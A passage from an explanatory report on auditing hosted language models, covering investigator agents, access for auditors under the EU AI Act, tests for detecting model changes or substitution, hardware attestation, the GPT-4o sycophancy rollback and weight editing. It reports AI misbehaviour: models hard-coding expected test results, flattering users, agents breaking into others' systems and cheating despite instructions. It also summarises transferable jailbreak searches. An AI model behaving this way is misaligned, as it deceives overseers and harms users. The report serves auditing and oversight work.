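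| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

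Tools that read or alter activations helped on only some of the models. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with ordinary chat. The agent detected one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 when it could set the first words of the model's replies with a helper's assistance.

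The agent was responsible for some of the failures. It never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the attempts that offered it without a helper. One model cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. A sparse autoencoder revealed a closely related feature about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might do better with the same evidence.

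The figures do not show that a customer's access is sufficient either. With ordinary chat, which every customer has, the investigating agent found the behaviour in about a third of attempts. The most successful tools did not use activations, but they gave the agent control over the raw text that enters the model, which a hosted service may not allow. If the vendor did allow this, the most promising tool for the shop would be the one that has the model write the user's message. One *AuditBench* model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no tool that used activations helped to reveal this. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts. The shop's model might similarly write messages that name the supervisor.

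### The dispute over query access

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit, because queries cannot rule out a failure and tend to miss rare triggers. Someone with the weights can instead calculate which small changes to an input would make a bad answer more likely, and repeatedly change the input that way. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights. This search is harder with text than with images, because words cannot change by small amounts, and it often produces strings that look like nonsense. But it can find failures that no person would think to test for. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an openly available model and sending the results to the hosted ones.

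A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying cause. Queries also provide little information about how to repair a fault. Examining the training data can reveal problems directly, and Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful content and child abuse material in widely used training sets this way.

In 2021, while lobbying on the draft of the EU's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for queries. It treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries test the actual system, work with any model design and carry fewer risks than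 deeper access, but it leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access.

The access an audit needs depends on what it has to establish. If the shop wants to know how often customers receive a late refund promise, it has to query the live assistant, because testing the weights alone leaves out the prompt, the index and the filter. If a regulator wants assurance that a model has no dangerous hidden tendency, queries are weak evidence, especially when models can recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators now need internal access for this reason.

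### Trade secrets and security

Vendors have good reason to worry about giving auditors access to weights and training data. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without paying, and competitors might learn how the vendor built it. Criminals could also use a leaked model without the vendor's safeguards. Casper and colleagues acknowledge these risks but argue that technical, physical and legal measures can reduce them to about the level that vendors already accept from their own staff.

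With remote tools, the auditor sends programs to the vendor's machines and receives only the results. The auditor can first develop the programs on a mock model with mock data. Some results would still reveal the weights. For example, if a unit in the network multiplies three inputs by three secret weights and adds up the products, an auditor who sees the inputs and the sum for three different cases can usually solve for all three weights. A small sample of the weights would reveal much less. The vendor therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone has to settle the resulting disputes.

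Supervised access at the vendor's premises is more flexible, because auditors can work directly with the model in a secure room and take nothing away. It is also more expensive. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Financial auditing offers examples of legal safeguards, including confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. Vendors' own employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them. Without a supporting law, though, a vendor may not be able to hold outside auditors to the same rules as its staff.

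*Frontier AI Auditing* likewise accepts that many details are legitimately confidential, and concludes that experts should inspect them under secure conditions. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, addresses the practicalities. It draws on a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and on discussions with 39 experts.

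In September 2026, the leading AI companies went further and committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings. These evaluators are meant to assess the risks of the most advanced models, so they are unlikely to investigate how a model handles a shop's refunds.

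### Who can demand access

The European Union has given one public body the power to demand such access. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build on. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives the current text of that article of the AI Act. After consulting a board of the member states, the AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds:

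- it needs to check whether the provider complies with the Act, and the information it has already requested under Article 91 is insufficient; or
- it is investigating systemic risks at EU level from a model that the Act classes as posing such risks, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusal. Before the Commission requests access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its tests and safeguards. The maximum fine under the Act's rules for such models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

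Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is much more specific. Under its Article 2, access may extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may include every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The list does not include training data, but employee-level access could cover it.

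The Commission may also tell the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This answers one of Casper and colleagues' objections, because the provider can't adjust the model to test questions it can't see. It also removes a record that would help the provider trace a leak, so protection against leaks depends more on the evaluators' own security. The regulation requires appointed experts to maintain confidentiality and follow security protocols. The Commission must examine their ties with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider may raise concerns about an expert.

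The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission cannot always request full access. Most models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. The unit responsible for the riskiest models is also small, and few independent evaluators are qualified to assess them, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

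The power to evaluate models under Article 92 took effect on 2 August 2026, but reports up to early December describe only requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked the two companies for more details, and that an open letter was urging it to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The Act may not cover these cases, however, since lawyers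 told reporters that its research exemption excludes the testing of models.

The European Commission is still working out how to use deeper access. Its *Call for participants* invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators, where the questions include whether these evaluators should see training data and what they may publish.

Article 92 gives no rights to ordinary users or businesses such as the shop. A few mistaken refund promises are unlikely to amount to a systemic risk or a breach of the provider's duties under the Act. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. If a downstream provider's complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear that provider's views before closing them without a decision on fines, but the provider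 does not gain access to the weights.

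## Reproducing a finding when the vendor can change the model

In March, the shop's assistant promised late refunds in 24 of 300 answers. Suppose the shop sends these results to the vendor in June, and the vendor's engineers reply that they asked the same questions and saw no such promises. Both sides may be right, because the same question can produce different answers for several reasons, most of which the vendor controls.

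### Why the same question gets different answers

One reason is the random choice of each token. The probabilities behind that choice depend on the score, z, that the model gives each token and on a setting called the temperature, T:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(zⱼ ÷ T) over all tokens j

Many services let customers set the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model answers the kettle question with "Yes" 2% of the time and "No" otherwise. At 0.5, the share of "Yes" falls to 0.04%, or about one answer in 2,400. If the engineers used the lower setting, they could easily have missed the behaviour.

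A seed is a number that fixes the random choices, so the same seed and the same probabilities produce the same tokens. In its developer guide, *Advanced usage*, OpenAI promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs with a seed. It also returns a code, the system fingerprint, that changes when the company alters the numerical set-up of its machines, which OpenAI says may happen a few times a year. Microsoft warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint both match. OpenAI may also be phasing out seeds. In a thread on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reported that the company's newer interface has no seed and that the older one marks it as deprecated.

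At a temperature of 0 the service always picks the most probable token, yet Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that hosted models still give varying answers. The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. A hosted service processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of such sums. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that the main reason answers vary in this way is that the load, and with it the batch size, varies. The answer to the same prompt can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service.

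These tiny differences can decide between two tokens that are almost equally probable, and everything after that token may then differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. Vendors can prevent it by running the model in a fully repeatable mode, but customers of a hosted model cannot turn on such a mode themselves. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one for SGLang, a program for running language models, and reports that it reduces performance by about 34%.

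The remaining causes are changes to the system itself. The vendor may add or edit a hidden system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on the platform X received a model with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The vendor may also quantise the weights, which means storing them with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. A weight of 0.41270 might become 0.41, and with 4-bit storage each weight has only 16 possible levels. Finally, the vendor may replace the model with a newer, smaller or differently trained one.

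| Cause of the difference | Does a seed fix it? | Does a dated snapshot fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Mostly, where the vendor offers one | No |
| Arithmetic that varies with the batch | No | No |
| Hidden prompt | No | Only if the vendor's promise covers prompts |
| Lower numerical precision | No | Only if the promise covers precision |
| Replaced model | No | Yes, until the vendor retires the snapshot |

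Every "yes" in the last column depends on the vendor keeping its word. Chauvin and colleagues note that users have no practical way to verify that a snapshot stays the same. Users can, however, test whether the snapshot's answers have changed by more than chance would explain.

### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor can use a two-sample test to check whether a model has changed. The auditor collects answers from two sources, such as the same service in March and in June, and starts by assuming that nothing has changed. If the two sets differ more than they plausibly would by chance, the auditor rejects that assumption.

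Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a rule, k, that scores how similar two answers are. Writing P and Q for the two sources and E for an average,

MMD = E[k(two answers from P)] + E[k(two answers from Q)] − 2 × E[k(one answer from each)]

If the sources are the same, answers from different sources are as similar to each other as answers from a single source, and the result averages zero.

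Suppose the shop asks about the kettle five times in March and five times in June and accepts only one-word answers. It gets five "No" answers in March, then four "Yes" and one "No" in June. Let k be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. All pairs of March answers match, so their average k is 1. Six of the ten pairs of June answers match, which gives 0.6. Five of the 25 pairs with one answer from each month match, which gives 0.2. The MMD is therefore 1 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.2.

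A permutation test shows whether 1.2 is a lot. If nothing had changed, the labels "March" and "June" would be arbitrary, and any other division of the ten answers into two groups of five would have been just as likely. There are 252 such divisions:

| "Yes" answers in the two groups | Number of divisions | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 120 | −0.24 |
| 1 and 3 | 120 | 0.12 |
| 0 and 4 | 12 | 1.20 |

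(The estimate can fall below zero because it never compares an answer with itself.) Only 12 of the 252 divisions (4.8%) give a value as high as the real one. This is just below the usual 5% threshold, so the shop can conclude that something changed. If there had been three "Yes" answers in June instead of four, the figure would have been 17%, and the shop could not have concluded that anything changed. With larger samples there are too many divisions to list, so the auditor's software tries perhaps 1,000 at random.

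For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token. In simulations they used 25 prompts, an average of ten answers to each, and up to 50 tokens per answer. The test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% across several kinds of quantisation and a watermark that alters word choice. When a model had been fine-tuned on computer code, the test also detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. So a significant difference in the answers to the shop's refund questions does not show that the vendor changed anything to do with refunds.

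### Checking which model a provider runs

Many companies sell access to models whose weights anyone can download, so an auditor can run the published weights and compare the answers with those of the hosted copy. Gao and colleagues did this in the summer of 2024 for 31 endpoints (hosted copies of a model), covering four of Meta's Llama models at nine providers. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They accepted either of two common levels of precision as faithful, and still found that 11 endpoints deviated from Meta's weights, including all four of Perplexity's. One of Perplexity's differed from the real Llama 3 8B about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

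These figures describe services from more than two years ago. A deviation does not prove deceit, since it can also come from a software error. Only two of the nine providers disclosed optimisations that alter a model's answers. One was Together AI, which Liang co-founded and whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

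A cheating provider could recognise repeated test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a method that asks each question only once and draws the questions from real conversations. The auditor sends 100 prompts to the hosted service and collects 100 answers to each from a trusted local copy of the model. The provider sees only 100 ordinary requests, and most of the computation runs on the auditor's machine.

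The local copy then scores every answer. For each token, the auditor looks up its rank in the copy's list of possible next tokens, from the most to the least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of these ranks. An answer made up entirely of first choices scores 0, and unusual wording scores higher. The hosted answer's position among the 100 local ones is

r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number of ties) ÷ 100

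where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the hosted answer scores higher than 37 local ones and ties with none, r is 0.37. When the hosted model is genuine, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how unevenly the n values are spread, after sorting them from lowest to highest:

ω² = 1/(12n) + sum of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With four prompts, perfectly even values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, giving an ω² of 0.02. Values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61 because the hosted answers are consistently odder than the local ones.

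Zhu and colleagues also simulated providers that swap the model for only some requests. They measured the test's statistical power with between 0 and 100% of requests going to the substitute, then averaged the results. An average of about 0.05 means the test detects the swap no more often than it raises false alarms.

| What the provider changed | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B stored in 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
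| Mistral 7B stored in 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Llama 3.2 3B stored in 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.2 3B stored in 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Gemma 2 9B stored in 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden prompt that disables safeguards (six cases) | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

On live services, both tests detected clear deviations in Llama 3.2 3B at the providers Nebius and Novita. Their results differed for a copy of Mistral 7B at Hugging Face, where MMD detected a difference in every trial and the rank test in 19% of them. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, MMD's detection rate fell to 21%.

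Hidden prompts cause a similar disagreement. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of five small models unchanged and added one of three system prompts: a single space, a short sentence or a customer-service text of about 50 tokens. MMD wrongly detected a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank test did so in 8. The single space caused this error in MMD for three of the five models.

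Wang and colleagues' own test compares tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to operate other software, rather than wording. It offers a model several equivalent tools, such as three that can all create a calendar entry, and records which one the model picks. Models have stable preferences among such tools. An audit uses 1,000 queries (50 attempts at each of 20 situations), costs well under a dollar, and compares the choices using MMD and a permutation test. It distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and raised one false alarm in the 15 hidden-prompt cases. It also found no difference between nine OpenAI models bought directly and the same nine bought through a reseller. To escape detection, a reseller that mixed in a cheaper model would have to use the genuine one for about 40% of requests in one case and 50% in another.

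Whether a hidden prompt counts as a false alarm depends on what the auditor wants to know. A customer who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model wants a test that hidden prompts don't affect. The shop cares about what its customers read, so it needs to detect a new hidden prompt that affects refund answers. It would do better to run both kinds of test and also check the token count that the provider reports for each request. If that is higher than the shop's own count, it suggests that the provider has inserted text. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, and found that 44% had token counts that differed from those expected under the model's official format.

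### Watching for changes without a reference copy

The shop cannot download its tuned model, so it has no trusted copy to compare with. It can only compare the service's current answers with earlier ones, and only if it saved those before the change.

Regular monitoring costs almost nothing if a service returns log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send a single letter, "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate between identical requests, so the researchers average ten readings from each period and apply a permutation test to the averages. Their method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, though all the methods they compared struggled with small adapters. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on full answers. The researchers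 monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months. Fireworks had the highest rate of likely changes, with nine across 14 endpoints, or 2.2 per endpoint per year.

The method needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints the researchers could reach returned. A change of graphics chip can also trigger an alarm, just as a change of weights can. After an alarm, the shop should therefore repeat its refund questions, since "x" doesn't test how the model handles refunds.

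### Why small substitutions go unnoticed

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways to detect providers that swap models and try to hide it. They trained text classifiers to distinguish each of four models from its 8-bit version, but accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. Earlier work had used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Benchmark scores also helped little. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Asking a model its name revealed at most its family, and a system prompt could usually make it give another name.

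MMD did poorly as well. For the smaller models, its power against 8-bit versions stayed below 20%. For larger models, it did no better than chance when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the substitute. Zhu and colleagues also had little success detecting 8-bit versions, and Gao and colleagues' own test detected an 8-bit version in only 7% of trials when it compared characters instead of tokens. An 8-bit model that passes every test may answer the shop's ordinary questions just as well, but it could still behave differently on rare triggers, and the customer has paid for a different model.

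Log-probabilities are much more sensitive to the weights, but they also vary with software and hardware. When Cai and colleagues ran the same model with different programs and graphics chips, the values differed within the first few tokens. An auditor who compares a provider's model with a local copy therefore can't easily tell whether a difference comes from the setup or from a substituted model. Even at a temperature of 0, none of 100 answers from hosted copies of two models exactly matched the local ones. The provider can also withhold log-probabilities, or return genuine ones only when it recognises an audit. The conference version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable", which is blunter than the wording of the first version.

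Chauvin and colleagues' success does not contradict this, because their method solves an easier problem. It compares a service with itself at an earlier date, which cancels out any quirk of the provider's machines that has stayed the same. This comparison can show that something changed, but not whether the provider was running the promised model to begin with.

### What trusted hardware can prove

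Cai and colleagues favour a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Recent Nvidia graphics chips offer one, which works together with a similar feature in the main processor. Attestation, the process by which the hardware vouches for what is running, works as follows:

1. The provider starts the service inside the protected environment.
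2. As the machine starts up, the processor computes a hash of the basic software it loads. A hash is a short code that changes if even one bit of the original changes.
3. That software checks the contents of the disk, including the program that runs the model. The program then computes the hash of the weights and refuses any that do not match.
4. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys, with which customers can open an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment.
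5. The processor signs a report of its measurements, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
6. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurements with those of the published program, and confirms that the connection uses the right key.

For a model with public weights, anyone can compute the expected hash and confirm that the provider runs that model. If the weights are secret, customers cannot use the hash to identify the model, but they can use it to verify that the weights in June are the same as in March. The program has to be open source so that outsiders can check it, including whether it adds a hidden prompt. In Cai and colleagues' test with Llama 3 8B, protection reduced total output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request. The larger obstacle is that providers have to agree to offer this protection.

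Attestation proves which weights ran, but not how they behave. If the shop's assistant runs in such an environment, the attestation report is equally valid whether the assistant promises refunds or refuses them. A matching hash would still help in the dispute with the vendor, because it would rule out new weights and leave the prompt, the index and the settings as possible causes. A different hash would prove that the weights changed but not by how much, because altering one weight in the fifth decimal place produces an entirely different hash. The report also does not show which chats were used in training. Matching weights may still give different answers, since attestation does not control random sampling or batch size. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

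### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI changed a model that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was part of a product with 500 million weekly users, and reversed the change within days. The new version of GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

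| Date | What ChatGPT users received as "GPT-4o" |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The old or the new version, as the rollout began |
| Friday 25 April | The new version, once the rollout was complete |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | The new version with a changed system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | The new or an earlier version, as a rollback of about 24 hours began |
| After the rollback | The earlier version |

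Suppose an auditor had asked ChatGPT on Saturday to assess 100 bad business plans, and it had praised 40 of them. On Monday morning it might have praised 15 of the same plans, because the new system prompt was suppressing a tendency that was still in the weights. During the rollback, two people asking at the same moment could have reached different versions. By Wednesday nobody outside OpenAI could have repeated Saturday's test, and the auditor's saved answers would have been the only independent evidence. A two-sample test on those answers could have shown that the model's behaviour had changed, but not that the first improvement came from a prompt and the later one from different weights. OpenAI is the only source for that information, and it did not say whether the restored version kept the changed prompt.

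OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and later admitted that its release notes had said too little. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

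OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined badly. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which may have weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. Outsiders cannot test this explanation without the training data, the reward signals and both sets of weights. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch.

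### What an auditor should record

The shop would have been in a stronger position in June if it had saved more than a list of bad answers in March. A useful record contains the following:

| Record | Use in a later check |
|---|---|
| The complete input, including system prompt, tool descriptions, stored memory and retrieved chats | Lets someone else send exactly the same request |
| Every answer and tool call, including the harmless ones | Allows a new count and a two-sample test |
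| Temperature, length limit, seed and any other settings | Rules out differences in sampling |
| The model name requested, the name returned and any system fingerprint | Shows which version the vendor claimed to run |
| Date, time, time zone, account type, and whether the query went through the app, the developer interface or a reseller | Places each answer before, during or after an update |
| The token count reported by the vendor | Reveals text that the vendor added |
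| Log-probabilities for a short fixed prompt, where available | Dates later changes cheaply |
| Any attestation report and weight hash | Proves whether the weights are the same |
| The definition of the behaviour, the grading instructions and the judge's version | Lets someone else grade the answers again |

The judge is often a hosted model too. If its vendor updates it between March and June, the rate of refund promises can appear to change even if the assistant's answers stay the same. Using one version of the judge to grade both sets of saved answers avoids this problem.

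The shop should also save a baseline before it finds anything wrong. Gao and colleagues' simulations suggest using about 25 prompts with ten answers each. The shop should leave some of these prompts out of any report to the vendor, so that the vendor cannot adjust the model to them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained to imitate a larger one's tool choices passed the test on situations it had trained on but failed on new ones.

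On the day of the audit, the shop can compute a hash of the record and deposit the hash with a third party, so that it can later show that nobody edited the record. The record may also need protection from the shop itself, because it contains real customer messages. If the customer with the toaster asks the shop to erase her chat, the audit file will also hold a copy.

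## Correcting a behaviour without removing it from the weights

With its evidence saved, the shop can try to stop the late refund promises. It can choose from six kinds of correction, each of which reaches further into the system than the one before:

| Correction | Who can apply it | What it changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Shop, or vendor for the text it adds itself | The instructions the model receives before every conversation | Restore the old text |
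| Output filter | Whoever runs it, shop or vendor | Which finished replies reach the customer | Switch it off |
| Retrieved document with the right answer | Shop, through the index | The text the model receives with some questions | Delete the document |
| Corrective fine-tuning | Vendor, on the shop's order if it offers fine-tuning | The tuned weights or adapter | Return to the earlier version, if the vendor kept it |
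| Steering | Whoever runs the model, so usually the vendor alone | The activations, while the model is running | Stop steering |
| Weight editing | Whoever holds the weights, so usually the vendor alone | A chosen set of weights | Restore a saved copy |

### What suppression means

A correction suppresses a behaviour on a given range of inputs if it makes the behaviour rarer there but leaves its cause in the system. Unlike a removed behaviour, a suppressed one can return when someone switches off or bypasses the correction.

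In the shop's audit, 8% of answers contained a late refund promise. Suppose a filter lowers this to 0.8%, and an assistant built without the 50 bad chats would make the promise in 1% of answers. If the rate returns to 8% when the shop switches the filter off, the filter only suppressed the behaviour. If the shop had removed the behaviour, the rate would stay near 1% without the filter.

Prompts, filters and retrieved documents leave a behaviour in the weights, because weights change only when someone trains or edits the model. A prompt or retrieved document changes the model's output by changing its input, and a filter acts after the model has finished. Fine-tuning and editing do change the weights, but the new weights may still contain the old tendency, and investigators have to try to bring it back to find out.

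### Prompts, filters and retrieved documents

The shop's quickest fix is to replace "Follow the refund policy" with "Refunds end 30 days after purchase. Never promise one later unless the item is faulty." Suppose the model's score for "No" to the kettle question is 3.9 points above its score for "Yes" under the old prompt, which gives "Yes" a probability of 2%. If the new prompt widens the gap to 6.9 points, the probability falls to 0.1%. A long and moving message from a customer might narrow the gap by 3 points and return the probability to 2%. An instruction can greatly reduce a behaviour without ending it, as with Kouremetis's agents, which still cheated in 8.5% of runs under a strict prompt.

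A filter doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but it makes mistakes. If 80 of 1,000 replies contain late refund promises, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 2% of other replies will stop 72 promises, let 8 through and withhold about 18 harmless replies. It may also miss promises in another language. If the assistant can issue refunds through the payment software, a filter that checks only text won't stop it.

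The shop can combine the prompt and the filter. If the prompt lowers the rate from 8% to 2% and the filter catches 90% of what remains, 0.2% of answers will still contain a promise. This assumes the two fail independently, which is optimistic, because an unusual wording may get past both. To confirm a rate below 0.2%, the shop would need about 1,500 answers with no promise in any of them.

The third option is to add the right answer to the index. The shop could add an entry that reads "Can I return a kettle after 60 days? No, refunds end after 30 days." Its similarity to the customer's question would be close to 1.00, so it would rank above the toaster chat, which scores 0.96. An assistant that fetches only one entry would then fetch the new one, but an assistant that fetches three would get both and could base its answer on either.

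Models handle such conflicts unreliably. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) notes that retrieval can fail because the model misinterprets a document or because the document is wrong. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model, on questions for which the system always fetched a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. The model answered 59.2% of them correctly. Most real searches return less contradictory material than this stress test, but the shop's index contains 50 chats that contradict its policy, so the shop should delete those chats as well as add the new entry.

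### Corrective fine-tuning and steering

The shop could also order further training on, say, 500 chats in which staff politely refuse late refund requests. The model might then refuse these requests for kettles but still grant them for gift cards. It might also start turning away customers with faulty goods, so the shop should include chats in which staff rightly grant a refund.

Fine-tuning can also affect how a model uses retrieved documents. Anand gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 factual corrections, one at a time, by training an adapter. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not change. Its accuracy on questions with conflicting documents fell from 59.2% to 47.1%, although none of the questions concerned a corrected fact. The shop is making only one correction, so it should expect a smaller effect. But its assistant relies on retrieval, so the shop should repeat its full set of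 questions with retrieval on, including those unrelated to refunds.

The vendor could also steer the assistant, as auditors do, without changing the weights. It would take the average difference in activations between replies that refuse a late refund and replies that promise one, and add it to the assistant's activations. Adding too little has little effect, while adding too much makes unrelated answers worse. The difference may also include traits the vendor didn't intend. If the refusals were shorter and colder than the promises, the assistant may become curt with everybody. Steering towards honesty had a similar side effect in *AuditBench*, where it produced false confessions.

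### How weight editing works

Weight editing aims to change one fact in a model without further training on examples. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), an influential early method developed on models such as GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first looked for where the model retrieves a fact. The researchers gave it a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations as it predicted "Seattle". They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring one activation at a time to its original value, to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. Across 1,000 facts, restoring activations in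 the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect.

They concluded that part of each middle layer works like a lookup table. Its input is a list of numbers that represents the subject (the key, k), its output is a list that represents what the model recalls about the subject (the value, v), and a table of weights, W, turns one into the other. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

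1. It runs a number of short texts that end in "Space Needle" through the model and averages the keys to get k\*.
2. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible of what it otherwise predicts about the Space Needle.
3. It changes W so that k\* produces v\*:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The term v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the wanted value and the current one. C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it reduces how much the edit disturbs other facts. The change is "rank-one" because it is the product of a single column of numbers and a single row.

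The formula also shows where side effects come from. If every key has length 1 and C is left out for simplicity, the output for any other key k changes by

(similarity of k and k\*) × (v\* − Wk\*)

If another Seattle landmark's key has a similarity of 0.6 to the Space Needle's key, its value moves 60% as far, and the model may start to place that landmark in Paris too. Only a key with a similarity of 0 is unaffected.

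ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, presented later that year, inserts thousands at once and spreads the change over several layers. In each layer, the change is

R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

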